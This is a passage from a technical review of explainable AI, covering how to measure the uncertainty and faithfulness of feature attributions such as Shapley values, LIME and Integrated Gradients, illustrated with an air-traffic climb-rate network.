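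Schiller and colleagues built a framework to compare uncertainty attributions, with eight measures of five properties. They tried it on a wine-quality dataset with 11 inputs and on images of digits, combining Monte Carlo dropout and a similar technique with several attribution methods. These are three of the measures for wine with dropout:

| Attribution method | Agreement between repeated runs | Rise in rank of an altered input | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
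|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.72 | 25.9 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.005 | −0.50 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 0.128 | −2.01 | 510.4 |

Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each input on the way from a reference case to the actual one. It involves no sampling, and repeated runs ranked the inputs almost identically. With sampled Shapley values, the rankings from two runs were practically unrelated, because sampling noise hid the differences between the networks. The sampled methods also failed on the second measure, which tests whether setting an input to an extreme value moves it up the ranking. A rise from fifth place to first scores 0.8, and a fall from first to third scores −2.

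But sampled Shapley values had the best score for sensitivity, so a developer who relied on that measure alone would have chosen a method whose rankings were close to random. On the digit images, every method scored below zero for the rise in rank, and Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the attributions or the measure was at fault. Their test of faithfulness replaces the inputs with the largest shares and checks whether the uncertainty falls, but the replacement can create an unfamiliar case and make the model more uncertain. An applicant who wants to show why an output is uncertain should therefore report several measures, and at least check that a second run gives the same answer.

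### Whether people decide better

These methods help a controller only if the extra information improves decisions. Löfström and colleagues left user tests of Calibrated Explanations to future work, and Schiller and colleagues did the same for uncertainty attributions. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) aims to improve understanding and trust, but more trust leads to worse decisions when the output is wrong.

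In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy directly measured how a model's confidence and explanations affect people's decisions. Participants judged whether people had high incomes, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Seeing the model's confidence led them to rely on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Feature attributions improved neither their accuracy nor their judgment of when to rely on the model. The researchers suggest that better decisions also require people to have knowledge that the model lacks.

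*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared showing people a model's confidence alone with showing them its confidence and an explanation. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but adding explanations to the confidence did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, in the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations made reviewers more confident without reliably making them more accurate.

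The way a system shows uncertainty can also affect how accurately people use its output. In 2024 Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people classified items with the help of a list of possible answers. They were more accurate with conformal lists, which are longer for harder cases, than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

These results favour showing a controller the range before adding reasons. Controllers may benefit more than the participants did, because they sometimes have information the network lacks, such as a pilot's radio report that the aircraft is heavy. A trial with controllers would have to include enough flights on which the network is wrong, because when it is right, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree would look useful.

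## Measuring the uncertainty of the explanation itself

The same program that shows a controller "aircraft type +350" could have produced a different number. The number depends on random sampling inside the explanation method, the reference flights, errors in the input data and the particular network that training produced. A developer can measure each effect by varying only that factor, repeating the calculation and recording how much the attributions change.

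| Source of variation | What the developer repeats | Does more computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling inside the method | The explanation, with everything else fixed | Yes |
| Reference data | The explanation, with a new sample of reference flights | Partly. It removes the luck of the sample, but someone still has to choose which flights count as the reference |
| Noise in the input | The explanation, with realistic errors added to the inputs | No, though better measurements reduce it |
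| The trained model | The training and the explanation, with a new random start or new training sample | No, though more training data may reduce it |

An interval covers only the sources of uncertainty that the developer varied. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that for global explanations, the sample of cases explained also matters.

### Sampling error

A simple example is a model that multiplies its two inputs. Each input has a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 in the case to be explained, so the output rises from 0 to 1. If the first input changes before the second, the output stays at 0, because 1 × 0 = 0, and the first input's contribution is 0. If it changes after the second, the output goes from 0 to 1 and its contribution is 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.5.

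When software samples the orders instead of trying them all, each draw in this example gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, which is a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of *n* draws has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. To get within 0.01, the developer needs 9,604 orders:

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.01}\right)^2 = 9{,}604$$

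A hundred orders would give only about ±0.1. In the controller's message, the aircraft type adds either 400 or 300 feet per minute. The standard deviation is therefore 50, and a hundred orders would give 350 ± 10.

Smarter sampling takes much less computation. If the program follows every random order with its reverse, each pair contains one 0 and one 1, and the answer is exact after a single pair. The climb-rate network also has only ten inputs, so 1,024 runs cover every combination for one reference flight. For a network that small, removing the sampling error makes more sense than reporting it.

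### Intervals from a Bayesian regression

Popular software fits a regression instead of averaging over orders. It makes copies of the case in which some inputs keep their real values and others take substitute values, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case, while Kernel SHAP uses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values.

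Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned these into Bayesian regressions called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They assume that the model's output *y* for an altered copy is

$$y = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

Here *z* records which inputs kept their real values (1) and which did not (0), *φ* holds the attributions, *π*(*z*) is the copy's weight, and *ε* is the gap between the linear formula and the model. The method starts from vague assumptions about *φ* and σ² and updates them with the outputs for the copies. This gives a probability distribution for the attributions, centred on

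$$\hat\phi = V Z^{\top}\Pi\, Y, \qquad V = (Z^{\top}\Pi Z + I)^{-1}$$

*Z*, *Π* and *Y* contain the records, weights and outputs of all the copies, and *I* is the identity matrix. The covariance for a given σ² is σ²*V*. The centre is what ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP would give with the same weights, so the Bayesian version only adds an interval. A 95% credible interval contains the attribution with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

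The same mathematics gives a rule for how many copies to make. After a first batch of *S* copies, the number still needed for a 95% interval is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S$$

where *s*² measures how badly the linear formula fits the first batch, *π̄* is the average weight, and *W* is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. Suppose 200 copies give *s*² = 0.01 and an average weight of 0.5. An interval of ±0.02 then takes about 570 more copies, and ±0.01 takes about 2,870. The number varies a lot between cases. For images of the digit 4, Slack and colleagues' estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision they wanted. A fixed number of copies would therefore waste time on some cases and be far too small for others.

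They checked the intervals by computing each one from 100 copies and counting how often it contained the attribution computed from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained that attribution 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. On the two tabular datasets, which most resemble the climb-rate data, BayesSHAP's coverage was below 90%, so its intervals missed about twice as often as they should. Even perfect coverage would show only that a short run predicts the result of a long run of the same method.

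### Reference data and repeated runs

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times, each time with a different random sample of 100 training cases as the reference data. These are their results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, whose top three inputs changed more than those of the other four model types:

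| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different top inputs | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the top input |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The attributions themselves changed little. On Give Me Some Credit, only a negligible share of pairs differed by more than the team's reference distance for randomly generated attributions. The rankings changed because several inputs had nearly equal attributions, so small changes were enough to swap them. Such swaps matter when a message names "main reasons". An error of 10 does not affect the order of attributions of +350 and +150, but it can change which reason comes first when they are +160 and +150.

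For one applicant in the German data, the model gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, but every pair of runs disagreed on the top three inputs, and the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. A lender could therefore print a different set of principal reasons for the same refusal on each run. This applicant was an extreme case, but the median applicant had three inputs that appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

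With a larger reference sample, fewer pairs have different top-three sets. On Give Me Some Credit, the share that differed fell from 49% with 100 reference cases to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to almost zero with all 313 training cases. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs from the neural networks still differed with the full training data, because 16 inputs have 65,536 combinations and the program evaluated at most 1,024 of them.

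The explanations are slow to compute. Explaining each of the 9,000 credit cases once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of reference data, using sixteen times as much would take more than two minutes per case, which is too slow for a controller.

These reruns are needed even when confidence in the output is high. Uncertain outputs generally had less stable explanations, but for several model types on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the explanations of confident predictions varied at least as much as those of uncertain ones.

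### Noise in the input

If a flight plan gives the planned climb rate with an error of 50 feet per minute, the attributions inherit some of that error. The developer can add random errors of that size to the input, recompute the explanation many times and measure the spread. There is also a shortcut, which Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, compare with the repeated calculation:

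$$\mathrm{Var}(e) \approx \sigma^2 J J^{\top}$$

*J* contains the rate at which each attribution changes with each input, and σ is the standard deviation of the input errors, which are assumed to be independent and to have the same σ for every input. For example, if the attribution to the planned rate rises by 0.4 for each extra foot per minute, an error with a standard deviation of 50 feet per minute in the planned rate alone gives that attribution a standard deviation of 20. The same formula works for errors in a network's weights if *J* contains the rates of change with respect to the weights.

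They tried this on a network that predicts cars' fuel consumption and one that recognises handwritten digits. For noise in the weights of the last layer, the shortcut agreed very well with the repeated calculation. For noise in the inputs, agreement depended on the explanation method. The two calculations agreed on both tasks for occlusion, which hides part of the input and records the change in output. But for gradient-based methods on the digits, the measured spread stopped falling once the noise became small, while the shortcut's estimate kept falling and so greatly understated the uncertainty. The network's ReLU units, which put sharp bends in its response, probably caused the plateau, since it disappeared when the team removed the ReLU activation.

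On the car data, two methods showed no spread under small noise. They compute the slope of the network's output, which is made up of straight pieces, so the slope stays constant until the noise reaches the next bend. Zero spread is correct for tiny errors but may not hold for realistic ones.

LIME and Kernel SHAP also have a plateau, because their sampling noise remains however small the input error is. The spread is therefore worth measuring first with no added noise.

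An explanation can be faithful even when input noise causes a large spread in its attributions. Shapley values must sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction, so if a data error changes the prediction, faithful attributions must change too.

### Another model from the same training

Two networks can be equally accurate and use their inputs differently. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares ten models of nearly identical accuracy on data with 20 inputs, and one input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), changing only the random starting weights often produced markedly different attributions. On image data, a stricter accuracy requirement hardly changed how much the models'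 attributions agreed, so developers can't count on resolving the disagreement by keeping only the most accurate models.

To measure this variation, a developer can explain the same flight with every member of an ensemble and take the standard deviation of each attribution. If the members are trained on different data, each usually gets a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the original data. The spread also includes sampling error from the explanation method, which the developer can estimate by rerunning the explanation on a single member, then subtract its variance. If an attribution has a standard deviation of 50 across the ensemble and 40 across the reruns, differences between the models account for a standard deviation of √(50² − 40²) = 30.

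Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when the model was retrained and when the reference data were resampled. Retraining generally had the larger effect on the two small datasets, which have fewer than 1,000 cases each, while resampling had the larger effect on the two with about 45,000 cases. An applicant with little training data should therefore not rely on reruns of one model to show that an explanation would hold after the model is updated.

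When one network's explanation gives all 500 to the aircraft type and another's gives all 500 to the registration, they can both be exactly right about their own networks. The average, 250 each, describes a system that averages the two networks' predictions, but it describes neither network alone. If only one network is in service, the spread between explanations shows how much the reasons depended on chance during training, not an error in that network's explanation. That dependence matters if someone wants to draw conclusions about aircraft or expects the next version to give the same reasons.

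Sign changes should be counted separately, because a flip from "climbs faster" to "climbs slower" is worse than a swap in rank. Hwang and colleagues rank inputs by absolute size, so their figures do not count sign changes. A developer can count how many ensemble members agree on the sign. If 20 out of 20 do, the share of retrained models with the opposite sign could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes showing users only the signs and orderings on which every sufficiently accurate model agrees. The controller might then be told that type and planned rate both raised the prediction, but not which mattered more.

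Training a hundred models takes a lot of compute, but there are approximations that need less. CXPlain, one of the methods tested in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022), trains a second model to produce the explanations and retrains only that model on bootstrap samples. Its interval therefore reflects uncertainty in the second model and leaves out the variation between networks.

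*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for decision trees that needs no retraining. A tree sorts each case into a leaf, and the leaf's output is the share of its training cases that belonged to the class. If 20 of a leaf's 60 training cases belonged to the class, the output is 0.333. Adding one case of unknown class would change the output to 20/61 (0.328) or 21/61 (0.344). The method distributes a few such imaginary cases among the leaves, first to minimize an input's Shapley value and then to maximize it, and reports both values. This is fast because, while the tree's structure stays fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs.

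For one patient whom the tree classified as not diabetic, two imaginary cases gave attributions ranging in size from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. Glucose and body mass index are clearly the two main reasons, but their ranges overlap, so the method does not establish which is larger.

Overlapping ranges can also mislead, because the extremes for two inputs may come from different models. Suppose three retrained networks give the aircraft type +350, +400 and +450, and the planned rate +300, +350 and +400. The ranges overlap, yet every network gives the type 50 more than the rate. To compare two reasons, the developer should compute an interval for their difference.

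The team checked the tree intervals against 100 bootstrap retrainings. For each case, they ranked the inputs by interval width and by how much their attributions varied across the retrained models. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, depending on the dataset, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The result for single trees may be weaker because retraining can change a tree's structure, which the method holds fixed. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the intervals are wide enough, since halving every interval would leave it unchanged.

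### What coverage can mean without a true attribution

No instrument measures the true attribution in the way that radar eventually shows the true climb rate, so studies of coverage have to use a substitute. Slack and colleagues used the result of a longer run of the same method. A developer could instead build intervals from 80 retrained models and test them on 20 others, which would show whether the intervals predict the attribution from another retrained model.

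Another option is to simulate data with a known right answer. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) did this for a global measure of how much each input reduces the prediction error. With 500 simulated cases, the 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time. The method also corrects an error that adding cases would not remove. If random sampling puts each estimated prediction off by about 0.1, squaring the errors adds about 0.01 to the average. The simulation results are good evidence that the statistics work on data like the simulation's, which followed bell curves, but they do not show that the statistics work on flight data.

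*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) constructs intervals for another global measure, the average absolute Shapley value, apparently for the first time. Both kinds of interval concern averages over many cases, so a controller could not use either to judge how far to trust the +350 for one flight.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives intervals for individual cases, with a conformal guarantee that holds for finite samples. Each interval is for the contribution of a whole type of data, such as all of a patient's images. But conformal prediction for climb rates can be calibrated against true values from past flights, whereas calibration for Shapley values has to use computed ones. The guarantee therefore applies only relative to those computed values, and any error they share goes undetected.

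Sanity checks can test an explanation without knowing the correct attribution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced them for ordinary explanations. The tester replaces the model's weights with random numbers, or trains the model on shuffled labels. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, extend the idea to intervals. Their expectation is that an explanation's uncertainty should rise when someone ruins the model. They tested four ways of estimating uncertainty on a small network that predicts Californian house prices. DropConnect switches off individual weights at random, and Flipout gives each weight a probability distribution:

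| Uncertainty method | Guided backpropagation, random weights | Guided backpropagation, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the ensemble passed every test. Flipout consistently became *more* certain as the weights became more random, so its intervals would have been worse than having none. These results favor retraining over approximations that need less compute, though they come from one small network.

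The tests are also easier to pass than they look. On images, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye checked only whether the map of uncertainties changed, not whether uncertainty rose. In their example with Integrated Gradients, the map went almost blank as they randomised the weights, which suggests that uncertainty fell, but they still counted the combination as a pass. The expectation that randomising the weights will raise uncertainty also makes sense only for uncertainty about the model. A network with random weights still computes a definite function, and its Shapley values can be exact, so a correct interval for sampling error need not widen.

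### Bias and variance

All the intervals in this section measure how much an attribution varies. The error of an attribution has a second part:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi - \phi)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi] - \phi\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

Here *φ* is the number that the explanation is meant to report, and *φ̂* is what the method returns on one run. The first term on the right is the square of the bias, which is how far the method is off on average. The second is the variance. Rerunning the method shows only the variance, because every run has the same bias.

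Hwang and colleagues found a clear example in K-means, which summarises the training data as 100 typical cases that can replace a random sample of reference cases. Reruns agree much better with K-means than with random samples. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three inputs differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. A developer who chose the method with the most stable explanations would have chosen K-means. Hwang and colleagues point out that the typical cases define a different reference population, so the K-means attributions may be correct for that population. They are still wrong if they are presented as comparing the applicant with real applicants.

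BayesLIME and BayesSHAP do warn of one kind of bias, the misfit between the linear formula and the model. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty of the attributions shrinks to zero, while the misfit settles at the bias of the linear formula. Whether the misfit matters depends on what the user concludes from the attributions. For the model that multiplies its two inputs, BayesSHAP would approach 0.5 for each, with an interval of almost no width. This is the correct Shapley value, but a user who concludes that removing one input would halve the output is wrong, because removing either one brings it to 0.

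If an applicant responds to EASA's 2021 objective by quantifying the uncertainty of the explanation, the result supports only the claim that the explanation is stable. Suppose a climb-rate network uses the aircraft's registration and ignores its type. The observational method may still report an effect of +250 for the type and stay within 2 of that figure on every rerun, although the true effect is zero. More reruns would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. To find the error, the developer has to change the aircraft type in the input and run the network again.

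## Testing whether the explanation describes the model

A model much smaller than the climb-rate network shows why neither monitoring nor an interval would reveal a false reason.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a model receives the same sensor reading over two cables and returns whatever arrives on the second, but the explanation given to the user is "the first input caused this output". In operation the two inputs are always equal, so the records would look the same if the model did use the first input. No number of records can refute the explanation, however well the model predicts. But anyone who can run the model can refute it by setting the first input to 0 and leaving the second at 1, because the output stays at 1.

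Narrow intervals don't help either. Suppose each input is equally often +1 and −1, so its average is 0, and both are at 1 in the case to be explained. The Shapley formula needs the model's expected output for each set of known inputs, and the observational method (also called conditional) differs from the interventional method in one row:

| Known inputs | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
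| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational column, whichever input is added earlier contributes 1 and the later one contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. In the interventional column, the first input never contributes anything, so the values are 0 and 1. A program can go through both possible orders, so neither set of values has sampling error. An interval around the first input's 0.5 would have zero width, even though the model never reads that input.

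Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an example of this kind in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the interventional method. They distinguish a property of an object in the world from the number someone enters into the algorithm. The two sensor readings move together in the world, but a person can set them separately when entering them, and the output depends only on the values entered. The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package, specified the observational method, but SHAP used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the theory should have specified the interventional method.

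There is also a case for the observational method. Sarpong and Commey cite an argument from risk management that the interventional method can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs, because it runs the model on cases that never occur. The observational method can also reveal indirect influence. If a lender removes a sensitive characteristic from its model, the model may reconstruct it from other inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that observational values can expose this bias by crediting the missing characteristic, though they add that a simple correlation analysis can also find such substitutes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both methods, and notes that the observational one needs a further model of how the inputs are related.

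Some researchers have proposed a compromise that computes interventional values using only realistic cases. This method cannot show which cable a model reads in the two-cable example. A model that reads only the first cable and a model that reads only the second give the same output in every realistic case, so the method must explain both in the same way. Telling them apart requires running them on a case that never occurs in practice.

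Real inputs are often less strongly correlated. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a case where the unused input matches the used one only sometimes. If the two cables agreed in 90% of cases, the observational method would still give the unused input 0.4 when both are at 1. But the inputs would differ in one record in ten, so an analyst could refute the false reason from the log alone. The climb-rate network is between these two cases, because its records contain many registrations of the same type but no registration with two different types.

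### Right for the wrong reason

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to understand human language, had learned to read people's facial expressions and could not answer when it could not see a face. The best-known machine equivalent is an image classifier described by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse pictures in a standard collection. The test pictures had the tag too, so ordinary accuracy figures did not expose the problem. A map of the important pixels highlighted the tag, and the researchers confirmed its influence by adding it to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

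The explanation was useful there because it suggested an experiment. Researchers have since tried to turn such experiments into standard tests.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the tester replaces the inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation scores. An insertion test starts with all inputs replaced and restores them in the same order.

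The climb-rate network predicts 2,300 feet per minute, and its explanation ranks the aircraft type above the planned rate. Replacing the type with the reference flight's value lowers the prediction to 2,000, and replacing the planned rate as well lowers it to 1,800. Replacing the planned rate first lowers the prediction only to 2,200, so the ranking passes the test. If the network identified aircraft by their registrations, replacing the type would leave the prediction at 2,300 and the explanation would fail.

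This checks the ranking but not the numbers. Infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, checks the numbers as well:

$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(p_k - r_k\right)^2$$

The tester makes *n* changes to the inputs, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. For change *k*, *p_k* is the fall in output that the attributions predict, and *r_k* is the actual fall. For the climb-rate message, the tester could replace the type, the planned rate, or both. The attributions +350 and +150 predict falls of 350, 150 and 500, while the actual falls are 300, 100 and 500. The average squared error is about 1,667. The pair +333 and +133 would have a lower error, 1,111, although +350 and +150 are the correct Shapley values. No pair can have zero error, because 300 and 100 do not add up to 500. The tester therefore has to decide in advance how much error is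 acceptable, and for which changes.

The main flaw of deletion is that the result depends on what replaces the removed input. For example, a model might return 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 5, so *b* looks more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each changes the output three times as much through *a*, so *a* looks more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens with linear models in general. Replacing pixels with zero favours methods such as Integrated Gradients, and adding uniform noise favours plain gradients. They also scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image network, and the ranking changed a lot depending on the replacement.

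Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 replacements, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data. Methods therefore score well mainly by quickly making the image look normal again. To address this, Picard and colleagues tailor the replacement image to the network so that the features in the second-last layer are driven to zero. This replacement balanced removing information and keeping the image realistic better than the existing ones did.

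The climb-rate network has only ten inputs, so its developers have an easier option. They can take the replacement values from several real flights, repeat the test with each flight's values, and report any case in which the verdict changes.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, address the problem of strange images by retraining. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works like this:

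1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with that of a random ranking.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network was 76.68% accurate. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the network, not because information was lost.

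Removing the pixels that gradients, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients ranked highest reduced the model's performance no more than removing random pixels, and often reduced it less. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which square many noisy estimates or take their variance, did far better than random.

One objection is that the retrained network is not the network that the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after the removal, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model. That is reasonable, but when accuracy does not drop, the test may show nothing about the original model. In the two-cable example, a retrained model can use whichever cable is left, so an explanation that names the wrong cable scores as well as one that names the right cable. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all of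 a set of redundant inputs is gone, and they recommend removing different shares of the inputs to find the point where it falls. This shows that the inputs are redundant, but not which one the original model used.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring attribution maps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses no information about the model and so cannot make a map more informative about it. Blurred maps also scored better in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions.

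The likely reason is that ROAR rewards removing compact areas. Song and colleagues compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total size, on photographs of birds. These are the retrained networks' accuracies, where lower counts as better:

| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
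| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle, like the random pixels, is chosen without any information about the network. A method may therefore beat random pixels only because its maps are smoother, and a fairer comparison would use random areas of similar shape. It is unclear how much of SmoothGrad-Squared's and VarGrad's advantage would remain in that comparison.

### Randomising the weights

The randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* are much easier to pass, because an explanation only has to change when the network's weights are randomised. Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation follows gradients back through the network but discards the negative ones. Its maps barely changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

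In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Pure noise would get an almost perfect score, because two random maps never look alike. Part of a faithful method's map may also rightly stay the same. Testers usually randomise from the output layer downwards, and if the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them cannot respond to it either. In Binder and colleagues' occlusion tests, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods that had beaten it under randomisation. However, their argument about lower layers is weaker once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then.

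The choice of images may also affect the test result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each image contained two objects and the network had to classify one of them. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the result also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. A failure is therefore a warning about using a method on a particular task, but not always a reason to discard the method.

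Passing the test is even weaker evidence that an explanation describes the model. Suppose randomizing the weights turns the two-cable model into 0.3 times the first input minus 1.2 times the second. The observational attributions change from 0.5 each to −0.45 each, so the method passes easily, even though its original explanation was false.

### Models with a known mechanism

None of these tests compares the explanation with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct explanation for a large network. Researchers can know it when they build the model or the data themselves. The two-cable model is a hand-written example, and *XAI-Units* (2025) builds a benchmark from unit tests, which programmers use to check one behaviour at a time. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) trained decision trees, whose reasoning can be read directly, and used them to test four of the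 faithfulness measures.

Another way to test an explanation is to leave the model only one useful clue. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. The networks classify the shapes with about 99% accuracy, and the paper infers that they must be using the shapes. Inferring a mechanism from accuracy is usually a mistake, but this inference is fairly safe if the backgrounds carry no information about the shape. It would not be safe for photographs of birds, where a species may always appear in front of the same kind of tree.

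The climb-rate developers could instead plant a clue in the training flights, an otherwise meaningless code that indicates the climb rate. They would train a copy of the network on these flights, then change the code to confirm that the copy relies on it. If an attribution method fails to identify the code, the developers should not use it to explain the real network. This is an easy test to pass, though, because a planted clue is probably simpler than anything the real network has learned.

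### How recent methods score

Many recent benchmarks apply the same idea to the internal parts of a model. The tester changes a part, measures the effect, and compares it with what the explanation method predicted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) uses four tasks and five language models. Attribution methods were among the best at finding which components and connections matter for a task. The benchmark also tests methods for locating a particular concept inside the model. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activity in supposedly more readable units, but these units did no better than the raw neurons at locating concepts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports gains from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

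Attributions can differ widely from measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) tested 116 sparse-autoencoder features by changing each one inside the model. The correlation between a feature's attributed importance and the size of its measured effect was only 0.26 for a linear model and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the linear model, the attributions did not predict the direction of the effect (−0.05), so they gave users no good reason to believe that a particular feature had pushed the output up. The model's own weights predicted the direction moderately well (0.41).

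*FlyHack* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses models of a visual system whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain, and measures the effect of replacing each connection. Compared with these measurements, the attribution methods generally ranked the important connections highly. But of the 400 most important connections (the top 20 for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour), Integrated Gradients left 127 outside its own top 40, and a faster approximation left out 72. The sizes of the attributions were meaningful only for the kind of replacement the method assumed, so the sizes of attributions computed relative to zero do not reliably predict what happens when a connection takes its average value.

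### What no attribution can tell a user

Suppose a flight differs from the reference flight only in its planned climb rate, which is 2,000 feet per minute instead of 1,500. The network predicts 1,950 for this flight and 1,800 for the reference, so the planned rate's attribution is +150. The attribution depends only on these two predictions, so a controller can't infer from it that a slightly steeper plan would raise the prediction. For planned rates between 1,900 and 2,100, the network's output could be rising, falling or flat.

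Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general theorem. It has four assumptions:

- The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. The theorem calls this completeness.
- If the model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. This is linearity. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
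- The input can vary within the range that the user asks about, and some of the reference data lie outside that range.
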